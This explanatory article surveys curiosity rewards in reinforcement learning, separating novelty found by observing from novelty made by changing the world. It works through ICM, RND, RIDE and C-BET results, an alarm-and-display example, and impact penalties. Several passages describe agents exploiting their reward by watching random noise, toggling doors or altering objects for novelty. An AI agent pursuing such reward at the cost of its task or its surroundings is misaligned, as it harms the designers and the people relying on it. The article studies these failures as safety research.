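# Observation-Seeking and World-Altering Novelty in Curious Agents

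## Curiosity rewards, new observations and changes to the world

In machine learning, a curious agent is a system that receives reward for encountering something new. It learns through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward usually comes from a task, such as the score in a game. A curious agent also computes its own reward from how novel or surprising its experience is, or how much it has learned. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, or curiosity reward, and call the reward from the task extrinsic.

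An agent can earn an intrinsic reward in two ways. In observation-seeking novelty, it discovers something that already exists, as when a robot looks into a room it has never entered. In world-altering novelty, it brings about something that would not otherwise have existed, as when the robot knocks over a shelf in a room it knows well. These labels are descriptive, and most researchers who build curious agents do not use them, because they mostly wanted to know whether curiosity helps an agent learn. The distinction matters when people also care about what the agent does to its surroundings.

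### What the agent sees and what is there

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual mathematical model of such an agent, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

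In its plain form, this model gives the agent the whole state, which real agents rarely get. The state is how the world is at a given moment, including everything the agent cannot see. The observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at that moment. Much of the literature uses "state" for both. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, on a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. They use "state" to mean the current camera image, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels, stacked with the three images before it. Rooms out of view are part of the state in the strict sense, but not part of the observation.

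An agent can get a new observation when nothing in the world has changed, and it can miss a change, such as a door swinging shut behind it. A reward that depends only on camera images may be just as high when the agent enters a room for the first time as when it wrecks one.

### Why designers pay for novelty

Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from. In the VizDoom task, the agent gets +1 for finding a vest at a fixed spot and nothing for anything else. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, and each attempt ends after 2,100. An agent that moves at random will hardly ever reach the vest, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from.

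Designers could write intermediate rewards by hand. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out the catch: to reward an agent for getting nearer to a goal in a maze, the designer must compute the shortest path, and that is the navigation problem itself. Plain random exploration has its own costs. As Amin and colleagues note, it slows learning down, and on a physical robot it can mean choosing unsafe actions again and again. They distinguish it from directed exploration, in which the agent uses what it has already experienced to decide where to go next. A curiosity reward is one way of directing it. The agent then maximises the sum

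r = e + i,

where e is the extrinsic reward, often zero, and i the intrinsic one.

This can work well. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character moves through many rooms, dodging hazards and picking up objects. With no access to the game's score, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and it found 21 in one run. It also scored points, because it needed some of the objects that score, such as door keys, to reach new rooms. The study was about exploration, but its result mixes two kinds of novelty. The agent changed the game's world by taking a key and opening a door, and it then saw a room that the game's designers had already put there.

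### Four families of curiosity reward

Count-based rewards shrink as the same thing recurs. The typical formula is

r = 1/√N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to s so far. The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Whether s stands for a state or an observation is up to the designer, and in practice it is nearly always something the agent can observe. Literal counting breaks down in large worlds. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, give the example of a simulated walking robot, with 20 numbers for its state and 6 for its action: with each of the 26 cut into just ten intervals, a table that counts every combination of state and action would need 10²⁶ entries. Practical versions therefore estimate how familiar an observation is from its likeness to earlier ones.

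Prediction-error rewards pay for outcomes that the agent's model predicted badly. If the model predicts x̂ and the outcome is x, the reward is the squared error

r = ‖x̂ − x‖²,

or, when the model assigns probabilities, r = −log p(x). With logarithms to base 2, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one to which it gave 1 in 1,024 pays 10.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues is a widely known curiosity method. It trains a forward model, a network that predicts features of the next observation from the current features and the action, and rewards the agent in proportion to the squared prediction error. ICM learns the features by training another network to infer the agent's action from two successive observations. The features therefore tend to omit anything unrelated to the action, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

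Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers for the observations the agent has gathered. The reward is the second network's squared error, which is high for observations unlike any the agent has met and falls as the agent gathers similar ones.

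Both rewards are squared errors, but the ICM reward measures the error in predicting what an action led to, while the RND formula does not include the action. The RND reward behaves more like a count. In a small trial with images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues found that the error on one class of digit fell as the number of training examples of that class rose. They also note that a prediction can fail because the model has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks information it needs or is too simple, or training did not find the best fit. Only the first cause makes a large error a good sign of novelty, and a forward model's error mixes all of them.

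Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about some specified unknown Θ:

r = H(Θ) − E[H(Θ | o)].

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the expectation is over the observations o that an action might produce. Suppose a box is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, so the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. A reliable look into one room removes all of it, gaining 1 bit, and a second look gains nothing. A look that gives the right answer three times in four leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty and gains 0.19. In realistic problems nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Houthooft and colleagues approximate them with a network that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, and they reward the agent after each step according to how much that distribution has changed.

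Change-based rewards pay for the difference between one moment and the next:

r = d(s, s′),

where d is some measure of distance between consecutive states or, more often, between consecutive views. This plain version has no memory. A light switch flipped back and forth pays the same amount every time, so some designers reward the rarity of a change as well as, or instead of, its size.

### Looking and altering in AI planning

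Researchers in AI planning distinguished finding something out from changing the world long before curiosity rewards existed. A planner that knows everything about its starting situation can compute a whole plan in advance, but one with gaps in its knowledge has to include steps whose only purpose is to find something out. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque formalized such steps in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change a world. They distinguished knowledge-producing actions, which change only what the agent knows, from ordinary actions, which change the world. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) illustrates both kinds. An agent that reads the combination of a safe learns the combination without changing the safe. An agent that drops something fragile breaks it and learns only that it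 has performed the action.

In *Formalizing sensing actions*, Son and Baral (2001) pair the real state of the world with the set of states that the agent thinks possible. In their example, a door is locked but the agent does not know this, so the set contains "locked" and "unlocked". If the agent checks the lock, the door stays as it is and "unlocked" drops out of the set. If it flips the lock, the door becomes unlocked, but the set still contains both possibilities, so the agent knows no more than before. If it pushes the locked door, the door jams and the agent can never open it. No fixed sequence of flips and pushes is safe for both starting positions, so the agent has to check the lock first.

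Thielscher, in *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, states as a theorem that pure sensing does not affect the state of the world. The proof is immediate, because an action counts as pure sensing only if it leaves the state unchanged. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a given act of looking is pure sensing. In *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Programs using ES*, Claßen and Lakemeyer (2006) describe a robot that can look for a box in a room or push the box to another room, and they state in a footnote that they assume looking has no side effects. They also leave out the robot's position and treat the trip to the room as part of the look. This is harmless for their purposes, but a curious robot may push a chair aside on its way to look.

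Some worlds satisfy the assumption exactly. *Adding Modal Operators to the Action Language A* gives the example of the card game Clue, in which every move changes what the players know and none changes the facts of the game. Other actions change both the world and what the agent knows. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner for a Unix software agent that separates causal effects (on the world) from observational effects (on the planner's model of the world). The agent can learn which files are in a directory by listing them. Deleting every file would also give it complete knowledge of the directory's contents, but few users would want that.

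### The sealed letter and the do-nothing test

A letter is a simpler example of the mixed case. If the letter lies open on a table, an agent can read it without changing it. If the letter is sealed and the agent cuts the envelope open to read it, the agent gains observation-seeking novelty, because the words it learns were already on the paper. But it may also receive a curiosity reward for the unfamiliar sight of the cut envelope. If the agent burned the letter unread, it would see something new but could never learn the contents. Steaming the flap open and gluing it down again comes close to a reversible change, which is one the agent can undo to return to the earlier state.

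Separating these effects requires two comparisons. The first is between the world after the action and the world as it would have been at that moment if the agent had done nothing. The second is between what the agent knew before the action and what it knew afterward.

An agent's effect on the world should be measured against what would have happened had it done nothing, because worlds also change by themselves. If rain comes in at a window and soaks a letter while the agent reads it, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count the damage as the agent's effect. If the agent shuts the window, the letter is the same before and after, and only the do-nothing comparison reveals that the agent saved it. The planning formalisms could do without this comparison. Golden and colleagues explicitly assume that no hidden outside events upset the planner's information, and in Son and Baral's model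 the state changes only when the agent acts. For knowledge, before and after is the right comparison, since an agent that stands still and watches may learn a great deal while altering nothing.

In most formal models, the agent's own position is part of the state, so a strict comparison counts every step it takes as a change. It therefore makes sense to list the agent's movement separately from changes to anything else. Chance events should also turn out the same way in both histories, or the comparison will count differences due to chance as effects of the agent.

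### What there is to be curious about

Whether an agent can satisfy its curiosity without changing anything depends largely on what it does not know. Thielscher imagines two robots in front of a closed door, beside a button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. The first robot knows what the button does but cannot sense the door, so it can never tell whether to press. It is missing the current state of the world, which it could learn by looking if it had a sensor. The second robot can see the door but does not know what the button does, so it is missing a law by which the world responds. It might learn that law by watching someone else press the button, but if it is alone, it has to press the button itself, which moves the door.

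The meaning of "information gain" depends on what the unknown Θ in the formula stands for. Θ can be the contents of a letter, but in the work of Houthooft and colleagues it is the laws that determine how states follow from actions. Their agent earns reward for whatever sharpens its beliefs about those laws. Although this rewards only knowledge, it can still lead the agent to change the world, for example by pressing every button in a building to learn what each one does.

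The outcome of a random event is another kind of unknown. Before a fair coin lands, there is no outcome for a sensor to detect, and past tosses help predict it only by revealing the odds. Those odds are a law that an agent can learn. Once it has learned them, a reward for information about laws falls to zero. Each toss is still as unpredictable as the last, however, so a −log p reward still gives 1 bit per toss, which is why some curious agents get stuck on sources of randomness.

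This is relevant to impact penalties, a safety measure that researchers have proposed for agents in general. An impact penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward and grows with how much the agent's actions change the world, or what can still be achieved in it, compared with a baseline. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects that nobody thought to forbid explicitly.

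Adding an impact penalty to an agent's curiosity reward should favor observation-seeking novelty, but might not eliminate the world-altering kind. Reading the open letter incurs no penalty, while an agent that wrecks a room to see the result is penalized for the same change that earned its reward. The agent can only get the information in the sealed letter by changing something, and it might still do so if the penalty is small or lenient towards reversible changes. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which kind of novelty each of the four rewards favors in a given environment, and how much a given penalty would subtract for it.

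## An alarm and a display: four kinds of curiosity reward in one environment

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps earning reward from flips of a fair coin, even when it knows the odds exactly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters in practice, using a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, and the environment's only reward was +1 for reaching it. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training.

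Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and they were worried about it before the experiment. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and describes robust exploration around such distractions as still an open problem.

The television experiment showed that an agent can waste its time, but not what such an agent permanently fails to learn or which other curiosity rewards have the same weakness. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) take up both questions in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, using an environment simple enough for them to calculate exactly which policy maximises each reward. They train no agents, so poor training cannot explain a bad result.

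### The machine

The environment is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or it never rings. At startup the agent chooses one of two modes and can never switch. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring (though not when), and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to button presses forever.

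There are three buttons, INSPECT, PLAY₀ and PLAY₁, and every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. The first press sets the mode. If it is INSPECT, it returns 0 or 1 if the alarm will never ring and 2 or 3 if it will, with a coin flip choosing between the two labels. If it is either PLAY button, it returns one of the four labels at random, regardless of whether the alarm will ring. After that, display readings and alarm readings alternate. In play mode, pressing PLAY₁ makes the display show 2 or 3, and pressing any other button makes it show 0 or 1, again chosen by coin flip. In inspection mode, the display always reads 0. In both modes, the alarm reading is 1 when the alarm rings and 0 at all other times, whatever the agent presses.

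The agent knows these rules, including the odds of the coin flips, and is uncertain only about the alarm. For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first alarm reading, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues study what evidence an agent collects, not the side effects of its actions. In this report's terms, the answer from INSPECT is observation-seeking novelty, because the alarm's schedule is fixed before the agent presses a button. The readings in play mode are a mild case of world-altering novelty, because the agent keeps a display changing just to see it change. Nothing breaks, and the only lasting loss is that the agent misses the answer. The example can therefore show that a reward favors making new sights over finding something out, but not that the same reward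 would lead an agent to do damage.

### When one record can stand in for another

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by the records of actions and observations they produce. Suppose a forger has policy A's record and wants to produce one that policy B might have collected from the same machine, starting from the beginning. The forger knows the rules and both policies and may toss coins, but does not know when the alarm will ring. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if, whatever the alarm schedule, the probabilities of the forged records can be made arbitrarily close to those of B's real records. A may run longer than B to achieve this. A explores strictly better if the forger could not do the same with the policies swapped.

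A forgery's error is the total variation distance between the real and forged records, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. Viteri and colleagues consider the best possible forger's error on the alarm schedule where that forger does worst.

An inspecting agent's record passes this test against every other policy. The record contains the startup answer and all the alarm readings so far. The agent's own display is dark, but the forger can produce the display readings by tossing coins according to the known rule.

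A playing agent's record isn't enough for the forger to supply the answer that INSPECT would have given. Suppose the alarm has been silent for a million steps of play. This record is equally probable whether the alarm never rings or rings later, so the forger must answer "never" with the same probability p either way. It is wrong with probability 1 − p if the alarm never rings and p if it rings later. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, and a coin toss makes both exactly 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 however long it runs.

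A longer silent record does not reduce the error, because for every length of record there is a possible alarm that rings later. The playing agent has little doubt, however. After ten silent alarm readings, the probabilities above put the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, and the agent will hear the alarm if it does ring. The error stays at 1/2 because the criterion requires an answer that is reliable for every possible alarm by some finite time. The playing agent's loss would be much smaller under a criterion that measured only average accuracy.

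### Counting labels

The count-based reward in this comparison uses pseudo-counts, a method that Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2016 for worlds too large for literal counting. It works out how familiar an observation is from how much a predictor changes on seeing it once more. If the predictor gives the observation probability ρ beforehand and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ),

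and the reward is 1/√N̂. In the version for the alarm, the predictor starts with a count of one for each of the four labels, so each has probability 1/4. After one sighting, a label's probability rises to 2/5. The pseudo-count for that first sighting is (1/4 × 3/5)/(2/5 − 1/4) = 1, and the reward is 1. The second sighting of the same label pays 1/√2, or 0.71, the third 0.58 and the fourth 0.50.

Here is one possible run of seven steps in each mode, with an alarm that stays silent. The playing agent presses PLAY₁ every time.

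| Step | Reading | Label when inspecting | Reward | Label when playing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | startup | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | display | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | alarm | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | display | 0 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | alarm | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 6 | display | 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 7 | alarm | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.58 |

The inspecting agent has earned a reward of about 4.6 and the playing agent about 5.7. The reward for the startup answer, the only fact worth having, was the same as for a random label.

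The gap keeps growing. Seeing one label n times gives a total reward of roughly 2√n, while splitting the n sightings evenly between two labels gives about 1.4 times as much. An inspecting agent sees at most two labels other than 0, one at startup and one if the alarm rings, so over H steps it can earn no more than 2√H + 2. An agent that always presses PLAY₁ earns at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps the two bounds are 18 and 18.3, and at 1,000 steps they are 65 and 85. So for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count reward skips inspection. The proof uses 64 for convenience, not as an exact threshold, so play may already be the better choice on shorter runs. With no horizon, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step falls to zero, so neither measure ranks one policy above another.

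In an even smaller example, a related reward, for spreading visits evenly over the states, keeps an agent from learning about its environment. The agent starts in one state and moves to one of two others, where it must stay. The action TEST leads to a state determined by an unknown bit, and so reveals the bit. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability. For any given value of the bit, TEST always leads to a single state, while RANDOM spreads visits evenly, so every optimal policy chooses RANDOM and never learns the bit.

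### Surprise that teaches nothing

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two prediction-error rewards for seeing something improbable. The Shannon reward is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's forecast gave the observation, and the Square reward is −p. For a label with p = 1/4, the Shannon reward is 2 bits and the Square reward is −0.25. The Square reward is never positive, so the agent does best by keeping it close to zero, which also means looking for improbable observations.

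As Aslanides and colleagues explain, a forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. The agent averages over hypotheses about its environment, so the probability it gives to an observation e is

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e),

where w(ν) is its confidence in hypothesis ν and ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is true. An observation can be improbable because the agent does not know which hypothesis is right, or because the right hypothesis itself involves chance. In an environment without chance only ignorance remains, and both rewards then lead the agent towards knowledge. Where there is chance, both pay for it as well.

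In the alarm environment, the Shannon reward at startup averages 2 bits in either mode. With INSPECT, one of those bits is the answer about the alarm and the other is a coin flip, while with PLAY both are chance. Every display reading after that is worth 1 bit in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. The playing agent also gets more reward from the alarm readings. The first is worth 0.81 bits on average to an agent that skipped inspection and 0.5 to one that inspected, because the agent that skipped it knows less about the alarm and predicts the reading less well.

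Play therefore yields at least as much reward at every step, and strictly more at every display reading. The same holds for the Square reward, so an agent maximizing either reward chooses play at every discount below one. A discount γ multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, so a low γ makes an agent short-sighted. A more patient agent still prefers play to the answer, and it values the display more. At γ = 0.9, the display readings contribute about 4.7 bits of discounted reward.

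These results concern perfect maximisers, and the evidence from trained agents is less clear-cut. Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation partly to avoid the television, since its prediction problem involves no chance. But random pictures can still be unfamiliar. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a test in a four-room maze where one room added a random number to the observation at every step. An agent with the random network distillation reward spent about two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained simply to reach a goal. The noise cut its success rate by about 11%, against 8% for the other agent, so the distraction did limited harm. The two agents also used different learning methods, which may account for part of the difference in time.

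In that maze the noise appeared whatever the agent did. *CIG* (2026) uses a distraction more like the alarm's display in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles. The floor within the agent's view takes on random colours that change only when the agent uses its "drop" action, so the agent controls when the colours change but not what they become. Agents in MiniGrid ordinarily use this action to put down objects, so the action that triggers the distraction can also rearrange the environment.

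### Influence over the display

Empowerment rewards an agent for its influence over later observations, whether or not the agent has seen them before. It is defined by supposing that the agent chooses a sequence of n actions in advance, drawn from some probability distribution. The reward is the largest number of bits of information, over all such distributions, that the final observation could provide about which sequence the agent chose.

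When the final observation is a reading from a live display, the last button press determines whether the label comes from the lower or upper pair, and a coin flip picks the label within that pair, so the agent has 1 bit of influence. It has none over an alarm reading, because it cannot affect the alarm, and none over a dark display. Display and alarm readings alternate, so a policy that inspects with probability s averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step in the long run. For any length n, every policy that maximises either this average or the discounted total skips inspection.

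The agent prefers play for a different reason here. The coin flips on the display add nothing to empowerment, so the agent would value a display without them just as much. It gives up the answer to keep a working control. Inspecting is also not clearly harmless, because it permanently switches off the display. An impact penalty for lost abilities might apply to that too, depending on its baseline.

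Viteri and colleagues do not test a change-based reward, but suppose the agent earns 1 whenever two consecutive labels differ. In inspection mode, that can happen at most three times, once just after startup and twice around a ring. In play mode, an agent that keeps pressing PLAY₁ sees 2 or 3 on the display and 0 or 1 from the alarm, so it earns the reward at every step from the third onwards. An agent with this reward would therefore also choose play.

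### Information gain and its limits

Information gain rewards the agent only for changes in its beliefs about the alarm, so the coin flips on the display produce no reward. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already shown that an agent with this kind of reward does not treat noise as information.

The agent begins with exactly 2 bits of uncertainty. One bit concerns whether the alarm will ring. The other concerns when it will ring, which is uncertain by 2 bits if it rings at all and so by 1 bit on average. An inspecting agent gains the first bit at startup and the rest from the alarm readings. A playing agent gains nothing at startup, then on average 0.81 bits from the first alarm reading, 0.49 from the second, 0.29 from the third, and less from each later one. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 1.7 bits for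 the inspecting agent and 1.3 for the playing one. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspection is the only optimal choice at every discount factor below one and over every finite horizon.

Without discounting, the preference disappears because every policy's reward stream, including these two, adds up to 2 bits. An agent that maximised this total would have no reason to inspect. It could skip the answer, keep an error of 1/2 forever, and still count as optimal. The reward averages over possible alarms and gives almost no weight to those that ring very late, whereas the criterion gives them full weight.

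Any discount factor below one breaks the tie, but the margin shrinks as the factor approaches one. Even at γ = 0.9, the margin is only about 0.4 bits. An agent whose reward added information gain and Shannon surprise in equal parts would choose play, because the display yields more than ten times that margin in surprise.

How a designer measures learning also matters. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other rewards for changes in belief. If q is the probability of a possible world before an observation and p is its probability afterwards, the Brier reward sums (p − q)² over all the worlds, the Hellinger reward sums (√p − √q)², and the Absolute reward sums |p − q|. For the alarm, an agent with any of these three rewards chooses inspection at every discount factor below one. Without discounting, the agent still chooses inspection under the Hellinger and Absolute rewards,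 but is indifferent under information gain and the Brier reward.

A second environment reverses that advantage. It has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. At the start, the agent can learn all four bits at once, or it can learn the first three one at a time and never learn the fourth. These are the undiscounted totals:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
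|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Readers can check the Absolute column by hand. When the agent learns the first bit, eight worlds rise from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to zero, a total movement of 1. The second and third bits each add another 1, for a total of 3. If the agent learns everything at once, the true world rises by 15/16 and the others together fall by the same amount, for a total of 1.88. The Absolute and Hellinger rewards measure the length of the path that beliefs take, so learning in several steps can earn more than learning everything at once, even if the agent learns less overall. The expected totals for information gain and the Brier reward depend only on where beliefs start and end. The preference for three bits holds without discounting and for any discount factor of 0.9 or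 higher, and it leaves the agent with an error of 1/2 on the experiment it skipped.

Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive probability at the start, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher undiscounted total of information gain. The same is true of the Brier reward. If each world has a probability of at least a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in the worst world, so a policy cannot do well on average while failing badly in one world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 1% allows an error of at most 16% in any one of them. The theorem does not cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible schedules with probabilities that shrink towards zero. Even where the theorem applies, an agent may be unable to learn everything. In another of their examples, the first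 action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unobservable, so every policy leaves an error of at least 1/4 on one of the two.

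## Doors and keys in MiniGrid: rewards for changing the environment

In the alarm environment, an agent with a change-based reward would keep a display running, because the display was the only thing it could change. In MiniGrid, an agent can change more things. The puzzles are grids of tiles that may hold walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, and pick up or drop an object. It can also "toggle" whatever is in front of it, which opens or closes a door, unlocks a door if the agent carries the right key, or opens a box. A seventh action, "done", does nothing in most puzzles.

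The agent sees a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it faces but cannot see through walls or closed doors. For each tile it receives three numbers, which encode the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open. Opening a door can therefore produce both kinds of novelty at once, by changing the environment and by revealing what is behind the door, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

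Most MiniGrid puzzles also build a new layout for every episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) argue in *RIDE* that this weakens the usual curiosity rewards, because an agent that rarely meets the same state twice finds nearly everything novel and can no longer use novelty to identify useful moves. They trained agents on ten-room mazes without any task reward. When the maze stayed the same, the count-based and RND agents reached the ninth room and the ICM agent the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, the count-based agent reached only the fourth room, the RND agent the third and the ICM agent the second. An agent trained with their own reward, RIDE, reached the tenth room in both cases.

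### Paying for the size of a change

RIDE stands for "rewarding impact-driven exploration". The reward is

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′).

Here φ is a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features. The numerator is the distance between the features before and after an action. N(s′) is the number of times the agent has reached s′ in the current episode.

RIDE learns its features in the same way as ICM, by training a network to infer the agent's actions. But ICM's reward is the distance between the predicted features and the actual ones, while RIDE's is the distance between the features before and after an action. An agent that can predict perfectly what it will see when it opens a door still gets the full RIDE reward for opening it, but no ICM reward.

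This training favours features that reveal what the agent did. The network should therefore keep track of a door that the agent can open and ignore the texture of a wall. It may also keep track of things that affect the agent but are outside its control. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel computed the distance from raw observations instead, the agent solved none of the tasks. They also prevented the reward from influencing φ. Otherwise, training could have raised the reward by moving the features of different observations further apart, without improving what the agent did.

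The divisor in this reward limits what the agent can earn by repeating itself. If opening a door and closing it each move the features by a distance d, a hundred toggles would earn 100d without the divisor and about 25d with it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested a version without the divisor in a maze of twelve rooms. The trained agent went back and forth between two states and never visited more than about ten different states in an episode, while the agent with the full reward visited about 100.

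The divisor discourages repetition but not change. An agent that broke an object beyond repair would earn the full distance as its reward, because it could do so only once. Putting an object back where it came from earns less than moving it somewhere new, because the agent has already been in the resulting state.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel expected RIDE's reward to persist through training, because opening a door changes the environment no matter how familiar the agent is with doors. In the twelve-room maze, the ICM, RND and count-based rewards all fell to very low values early on, while RIDE's was still higher after 100 million frames. However, in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) found that RIDE's reward also faded quickly when they trained agents in MiniGrid without a task reward. The formula doesn't guarantee a lasting reward, because the distance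 it measures depends on the scale of the features, and the prediction error can fall just because all the features shrink together.

### What each action earns

Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained the agents on seven-room mazes, then averaged the curiosity reward for each type of action over 100 episodes in one maze. The last two columns of the table are ratios calculated from their figures.

| Reward | Opening a door | Turning | Moving forward | Door ÷ turn | Door ÷ forward |
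|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0071 | 0.0181 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Each reward has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. With RIDE, opening a door earned almost seven times as much as turning and 2.7 times as much as stepping forward. With RND and ICM, the agent earned nearly the same reward for every action. These agents had finished training, so most of what they saw was familiar and they could predict most of what happened next. The small errors that remained gave them little reason to prefer opening a door to walking.

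Raileanu and Rocktäschel wanted to explain why RIDE explores well, and they did not separate observation-seeking from world-altering novelty. The reward they report for opening doors reflects both the door's movement and the sight of the room behind it. A glass door would separate the two, because opening it would reveal nothing new. Turning replaces much of what the agent sees and changes only the agent's direction, yet it earned the smallest reward. This suggests that bringing new tiles into view is not enough to earn a large reward from RIDE.

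The strength of RIDE's preference for opening doors varies between mazes. In the twelve-room maze, opening a door earned 3.6 times as much reward as a step forward. In a harder maze with locked doors and keys hidden in boxes, the average reward was 0.0005 for opening a door and 0.0003 for actions that did not involve objects, a ratio of about 1.7, compared with 1.4 for RND. Because the RIDE figures have only one significant digit, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3. The evidence for a strong preference is therefore good only in mazes where doors are the main thing to change.

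### Paying for rare changes

Parisi and colleagues reward the rarity of a change instead of its size. Their method, C-BET ("change-based exploration transfer"), uses the formula

r = 1/(N(s′) + N(c)),

where c is the difference between the agent's surroundings before and after the action. N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts occurrences of the change.

The idea is that rare changes are interesting in themselves and that actions without effect should earn little reward. Bumping into a wall and trying a locked door without a key both produce the same change, "nothing", whose count soon becomes large. Once that count reaches 999, another failed attempt earns at most 0.001. A change that the agent has never caused before, leading to a state it has never seen, earns 0.5. If the change is new but the agent has now been in the resulting state 99 times, the reward is only 0.01. The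 reward is therefore highest when both the change and the state are rare. The size of the change doesn't affect the reward, so moving a cup would earn as much as demolishing a wall if both were equally unusual.

Counts only grow, so this reward would eventually vanish. Parisi and colleagues prevent that by resetting each count at random, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every step. They decided against RIDE's method of resetting counts at the start of each episode, and explain why with a small example. An agent starts every episode at a fork. One branch leads to two places it can alternate between, and the other leads to a dead end. If the counts reset every episode, alternating always earns more, so the agent never visits the dead end.

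In the main experiment, agents first explored three MiniGrid puzzles with only their curiosity reward. Parisi and colleagues then tested the resulting policies, without further training, in ten puzzles, seven of them new. They counted "unique interactions", meaning pickups, drops and toggles that produce a change not seen before. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the same key on the same tile scores only two. C-BET agents made the most unique interactions overall and reached the task goals most often. The RIDE, RND and ICM agents did little better than a random policy.

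The plain count-based agent also interacted with objects a lot, even though its reward depended only on how often it had visited a state. Most of these interactions took place in unfamiliar mazes, where the keys were hidden in boxes and the agent rarely reached the goal. In puzzles it knew from training, it handled few objects and often reached the goal. It received no reward during this test, so its behaviour in the unfamiliar mazes was a habit from training. Rewarding an agent only for reaching new states therefore does not ensure that it will leave objects alone.

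Unique interactions measure how much an agent changes its environment, but not whether those changes are harmful. Picking up a key is easy to undo, and many of the tasks require it. A similar measure for a real house would count moving a chair the same as breaking a vase.

### A ball that changes colour

An agent can learn almost nothing from some of the changes it makes. Raileanu and Rocktäschel placed a ball in the seven-room maze and made it switch to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. This is a version of the noisy television, but the agent actually alters an object in the world.

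The ICM agent's performance dropped, as it had with the television. The count-based agent needed more training, probably because each new colour made a familiar scene count as a new state. RIDE still learned the task, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel attribute to its features, whose training does not require them to represent things the agent cannot influence.

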